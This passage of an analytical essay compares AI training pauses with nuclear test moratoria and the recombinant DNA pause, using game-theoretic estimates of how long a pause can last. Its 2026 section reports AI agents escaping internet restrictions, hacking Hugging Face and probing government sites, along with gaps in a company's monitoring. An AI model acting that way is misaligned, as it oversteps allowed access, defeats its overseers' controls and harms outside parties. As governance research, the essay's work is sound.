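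A pause that people expect to fail is easier to break. According to McDonnell, short time horizons also weakened the nuclear test moratorium. A government that believed permanent dominance was a year away would have little reason to look further ahead.

### How the pause itself changes the calculation

If chips keep accumulating during a pause, the time available to respond to a violation shrinks. In Gan's model, the follower country starts six months behind. If it cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less and less to learn from a leader that had stopped. During the pause, computing power doubles every six months while neither country's AI advances. A secret project could therefore catch up in 8.6 months if it began after one year of full compliance, and in 5.7 months if it began after two.

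Shorter catch-up times call for more monitoring, and each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the pause. With Gan's values the two limits meet at month 18.9, after which the countries can no longer sustain the pause voluntarily. The other cases show what affects that date most:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month the pause is sustainable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Response takes two months instead of none | 10.9 |
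| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never sustainable |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

The dates are illustrations, as Gan says, because nobody has measured the payoffs or the cost of monitoring. The decline in response time is better supported, since it follows from letting chips accumulate while progress stays frozen. Gan assumes that being overtaken is a serious loss in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would pull ahead while the leader waited out a three-year pause. The leader would then restart and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that milestone mattered, the follower would not benefit from cheating.

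A closer rival leaves much less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for a pause to start under Gan's baseline monitoring cost. Export controls and better security against theft would delay the follower, while letting rival inspectors read a laboratory's code might help it catch up sooner.

Better algorithms increase the number of possible violators, which alone makes any measure harder to enforce, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. If two parties each had a 2 percent chance of cheating in a year, the chance that at least one did would be 4 percent. With twenty parties it would be 33 percent.

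Some defenders of a managed slowdown would still keep building chips, partly because extra computing power would let companies use safer but less efficient methods. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* accepts that this creates a dangerous stockpile, and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" in response. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its chips abroad so that the other could not seize them. Both would be left with the smaller stocks at home that they had agreed in advance.

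The idea addresses the right problem but would be demanding for governments. Each would have to put some of its most valuable equipment within its rival's reach and trust its own staff to wreck it during a crisis, possibly on a false alarm. Limiting chip production would be simpler, but it would mean giving up the benefits of the extra computing power.

A country that can restart training quickly deprives a cheater of its head start, whereas the United States was unprepared in 1961 and was slow to resume nuclear testing. But the trained teams, finished plans and waiting chips that allow a quick restart also make it easier for the country itself to cheat, and its rival can't easily tell a precaution from preparations to leave. Restart plans and staff seem safer to keep than growing stocks of chips, because they speed up a response without speeding up a secret training run as much as extra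 chips would. The parties could also declare their plans and staff so that a drill isn't mistaken for a breakout.

### Pausing alone, conditionally or together

A country that pauses alone doesn't need its rival's consent, and there is no agreement for the rival to violate. But it does need to know how close the rival is, because in Gan's model it can pause for at most 12 months before the rival overtakes it. Gan took that figure from the AI Futures Project, which nevertheless suggests a temporary American pause as a first step.

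Gan's results raise doubts about the project's next steps, which include a ceiling on risk and a rule that companies use only older models for AI research. In simulations where a follower was racing the leader, the chance of a global catastrophe rose from 80 percent to 97 percent under the risk ceiling and to 87 percent under the older-model rule. Both rules slowed the leader late in the process, when AI was already very capable, so the follower could catch up and add its own risks.

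The comparison with a mutual pause depends heavily on whether the first country to reach the most advanced AI can end the danger from the other country's AI. These are Gan's estimates of the chance of catastrophe:

| Scenario | If the first country to finish ends the danger | If both countries continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
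| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The percentages depend on the assumption that unrestrained development is extremely dangerous, so the differences between them are more useful than the percentages themselves. For a pause of only 12 months, Gan finds little difference between a mutual pause, at 27 percent, and the leader stopping alone. The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer.

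Under a conditional pause, each country stops training for as long as the other does. The pause can start with a public statement, but each government then decides for itself whether the other has broken the condition. Without agreed inspections to settle the question, they would be relying on the interpretation of doubtful evidence, the least dependable part of the process.

A conditional offer is a more promising way to reach a mutual agreement. Choussat and Khoja suggest that the United States slow down at home and offer China reciprocal audits. They think China would have a strong incentive to accept if AI were already destabilising both countries. If China needed a year to catch up, the United States could stop for three or four months while it waited for an answer. It would lose part of its lead, but could resume if China refused.

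## Why other pauses held or ended

If the deterrence formula is roughly right, pauses should last when nobody gains much by resuming and fail when somebody does. The nuclear test moratorium that collapsed in 1961 fits this prediction, and so does the virus funding pause, which required little sacrifice from the government. But two cases are a weak test, and other things went wrong in both. Nuclear testing since the 1990s, genetic engineering in the 1970s and the AI industry itself offer more evidence.

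### Nuclear testing since the 1990s

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in October 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in September 1992. The halt that followed has lasted more than thirty years, compared with less than three for the 1958 moratorium.

The nuclear testing moratorium of the 1990s began as separate, temporary halts. Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year Soviet halt in October 1991, and Russia extended it. In 1992 the US Congress put a nine-month halt into a spending bill, which President George H. W. Bush signed reluctantly, and President Clinton later extended the halt. Nobody could have been sure this would work, because an earlier attempt had failed. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him, but the Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

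Not all other countries went along with the pause on nuclear testing in the 1990s either. China continued testing until July 1996. France stopped in 1992, then ran six more tests in the South Pacific in 1995 and early 1996, despite protests and boycotts of French wine. It wanted to check a new warhead and collect data for computer simulations that would replace future tests. It then closed the test site for good.

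In September 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. According to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, 179 countries have ratified it. It will take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. American law had banned tests after September 1996 unless another country tested, so India's tests lifted the ban, but American presidents kept to the moratorium anyway.

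Monitoring is much better than it was in 1958. The treaty's organisation in Vienna has built most of a planned network of 321 stations, although the treaty is not in force. The plan includes 170 seismic stations, 60 that detect very low-frequency sound in the air, 11 that detect sound in the oceans, and 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles. All member states receive the data, so no government has to rely on another's count of earthquakes. Engineers designed the network to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere, and in many places it can detect smaller ones. In 2006, when the network was still far from complete, it detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than a kiloton.

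The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect. Even then, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each inspection, so an inspection would be harder to get than a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A change in the countries' need for testing probably did more than detection to keep the moratorium in place. In the mid-1990s the United States began a programme called stockpile stewardship to keep its weapons reliable without exploding them. Scientists run simulations on supercomputers, check them against records of more than a thousand past tests, and carry out subcritical experiments, which compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The heads of the weapons laboratories report every year on whether they need a real test, and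 they have not asked for one. The programme costs billions of dollars a year, and that funding also made the laboratories much more willing to accept a test ban.

An AI pause that let companies keep running their finished models would be a little like stewardship, because each party would keep what it already had. But simulation has mostly preserved old bomb designs, whereas a company could use its existing models to invent better training methods.

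The pause in nuclear testing has also held partly because China has a reason not to test, even without a treaty. The United States has carried out 1,054 tests and China 45. Another Chinese test could help China's warhead designers, but it would also free the Americans, who have far more experience, to test again. China's reason to hold back is weaker if its leaders now want new types of warhead.

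The moratorium on nuclear testing has been under strain since 2025. That October, President Trump said he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon explained that this did not mean nuclear explosions. Russia then told its officials to study preparations for testing. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which they deny. In February 2026 an American official in Geneva accused China of a secret test in June 2020. The head of the monitoring organisation replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time.

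Both could be right if the explosion was very small or muffled. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, much as nobody defined a test in 1958. The United States reads the treaty as banning any yield, and since 2019 it has accused Russia of breaking that standard. The network can miss an explosion far below a kiloton, so the governments cannot settle the argument with the evidence everyone shares. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to make muffled tests easier to recognise. The problem first worried Eisenhower almost seventy years earlier.

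The United States has also raised the accusations with China privately, on the margins of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, according to Williams (2026), *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges*. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the United States is now pressing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. So far no country has openly resumed testing. The suspicion of small violations seems less dangerous than what a government might conclude from it, as when the United States loosened its own limit in August 1961.

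### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They asked NIH to write safety guidelines and promised an international meeting early the next year.

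The pause had no inspectors and no penalties, but it held. Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed it, and nobody has produced evidence of a clear violation. It lasted about seven months, until some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They recommended allowing most of the work under precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They also recommended continuing to hold back the most dangerous experiments. NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976.

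Several things made the 1974 pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew one another. Scientists get credit for an experiment only by publishing it, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to reveal the violation to benefit from it. Stanley Cohen, who signed the letter calling for the pause, also supplied a widely used plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria). He had already asked people who wanted it to promise not to use it for certain dangerous combinations. Everybody also knew roughly when the pause would end and what would replace it.

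Compliance was less reliable once money and a race were involved. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to copy the gene for insulin, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the copies, and the public heard about it only months later. This was a mild breach, and it broke the guidelines rather than the pause. But AI companies are constantly in this kind of commercial race.

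### The six-month pause that nobody took, 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published the open letter that made the idea of an AI pause widely known. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all key developers, and they wanted governments to impose it if it could not happen quickly. The letter eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures.

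No developer announced a pause, and no government ordered one. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month that he registered a new AI company. Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical nuance, but also that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If so, OpenAI may have met part of the request for a while because of its own schedule, and nobody outside the company could have distinguished this from a pause.

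The limit was also hard to apply. OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4's training run, so other developers had no figure to stay below. Competitors behind OpenAI would have given up their chance to catch up, while OpenAI kept selling the best model. The proposal failed at the start for reasons that have little to do with cheating, so its failure is almost no evidence about whether a pause that companies did accept would last.

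### Company pauses in 2026

By 2026 the leading companies were willing to stop some training for short periods and on their own terms. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It had also stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

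Parts of the pause lasted longer than the two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with many jobs involving its coming Astra model, until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. It moved safety research first. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller runs and customer services continued. OpenAI said it intended to involve outside organisations, but at that stage nobody outside the company was checking what had stopped.

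The next day, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The halt was probably under way, or only just over, when Axios published. If outsiders can't tell that a leading company has stopped training for weeks, they also won't know when it resumes.

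OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped all tool use by them, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI now says the pause began on 20 September, but Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported it as a decision made on the 25th, the day it became public, so the starting date depends on the company's account. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

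OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began. During the pause, it had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. No one outside OpenAI had to agree that the condition for resuming was met. Later that month the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described other weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, which they had found in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the evaluators had not verified this.

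On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the main training run, for its next model from November to January. The delay did not follow an incident. Its purpose is to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, and Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment. Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models continue.

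Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 percent that day, although other news may have helped.

The six-week delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that it will push that date back by two to three days, around 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues in the meantime, so the company still learns most of what it would have learned. The estimate covers only the postponed run. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026),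 *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, objects that the delay is one of several steps that set the company back, and that moving the staff might well slow it more.

Anthropic's other experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, might do more. Lifland estimates that if a company kept to this wait throughout the period of rapid AI self-improvement, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026). The two estimates rest on the same group's model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Both delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the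 risk.

Outsiders currently cannot independently confirm Anthropic's delay, but it may be the easiest of the 2026 pauses to check. Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. METR has already used Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews to estimate that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Evaluators with that kind of access could probably tell whether a large pretraining run had begun, but they could not make other companies pause. Each of these companies stopped on its own, and such pauses stay short because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, as the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now 1,386 of them, had pointed out.

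### Seven suspected causes

The entries below show how seven things that might end or prevent a pause match the six cases. They are judgements, and some are close calls.

| Possible cause | Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Virus funding, 2014–17 | Nuclear tests since the 1990s | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | 2023 letter | Companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising gain from resuming | Yes | No | Not until recently | No | Yes | Yes |
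| An outsider who never joined | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known | Yes | Yes |
| Vague or narrow scope | Vague | Vague | Vague at tiny yields | Narrow | Vague | Narrow |
| No independent check | Underground only | Yes | Only for tiny tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expiry date with no successor | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Domestic pressure to resume | Yes | Weak | Not until recently | Weak | Yes | Yes |
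| Unequal readiness | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Outcome** | Collapsed | Review process replaced it | Holding, under strain | Guidelines replaced it | Never began | Ended as planned, or still running |

For the 2023 letter, the entries describe why companies had reason to refuse, since there was no pause to end.

The best-supported explanation for why pauses end is a rising gain from resuming. The gain was rising in 1961 and 2023, and was absent or small in the cases that lasted. France's 1995 tests also fit, because France still had something to learn from testing and stopped once it had learned it. The company pauses are the exception, since each company kept its word while losing ground to competitors. But those pauses lasted only eleven days or a few weeks, so the companies lost little by waiting. Nothing in 2026 shows what a company would do in the eighth month of a pause.

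Domestic pressure to resume was strong in nearly the same cases where the gain from resuming was large, so we can't use these cases to separate their effects. People press their government to resume when they expect to profit from it. The American weapons laboratories are the most useful example, because the stockpile stewardship program gave them money and interesting work in place of nuclear tests, and their opposition to ending the tests weakened.

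The presence of an outsider is a poor explanation by itself for why a pause ends. An outsider probably matters only when it is close behind those pausing. The moratorium on nuclear testing among the larger powers survived tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which could overtake the United States or Russia by testing. A Chinese AI developer outside an American pause could catch up within a year or so, and companies competing for the same customers can catch up sooner.

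The lack of an independent check also doesn't predict which pauses end. The recombinant DNA pause held without one, and the Soviet Union left the nuclear test moratorium openly in 1961. But without checks, breaches can go unnoticed, as NIH found with the work in Wuhan. The test moratorium with the best monitoring has also lasted the longest, but it benefited from simulation and American superiority too. Scientists who publish their results are also a special case, because AI companies publish less every year and a military project would publish nothing.

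Vague wording has caused arguments in every case where it appeared, but it has not clearly ended a pause. It let the United States carry out hydronuclear experiments, and it is why the dispute over very small nuclear tests continues today. A narrow scope seems to make a pause easier to keep but less useful. Anthropic's delay, for example, is likely to gain only two or three days.

The evidence on expiry dates is mixed. The pauses that gave way to new rules either had no fixed end or had a meeting already planned. The nuclear test moratoriums of the early 1990s had expiry dates, but governments renewed them until a treaty was ready. The 1958 test moratorium failed, but it lasted twenty months past its formal expiry. Unequal readiness to test made leaving attractive in 1961. It has not done so since, although the United States would need two or three years to prepare a fully instrumented test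 and Russia says its test site is ready.

Six cases cannot settle why pauses hold or end. They were chosen because they are well known or close to AI, so pauses that failed quietly are missing. They also differ in size, length and subject in ways the table doesn't show. For example, recombinant DNA research made no money in 1974, and the test moratoria stopped a few dozen explosions a year rather than a whole industry's main work.

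There is also a simple statistical problem. Count the 1958 moratorium and the 2023 letter as failures and the other four as successes. The gain from resuming then matches five of the six outcomes. But suppose the entries in each row were coin flips with no connection to the outcomes. Any one row would match at least five of six by luck 7 times in 64, and the chance that at least one of seven rows did so would be

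1 − (57/64)⁷ ≈ 56 percent

The stronger evidence that the gain matters comes from what officials said and did in particular cases, above all the Soviet preparations in 1961 and the American decision to fund simulation instead of tests.
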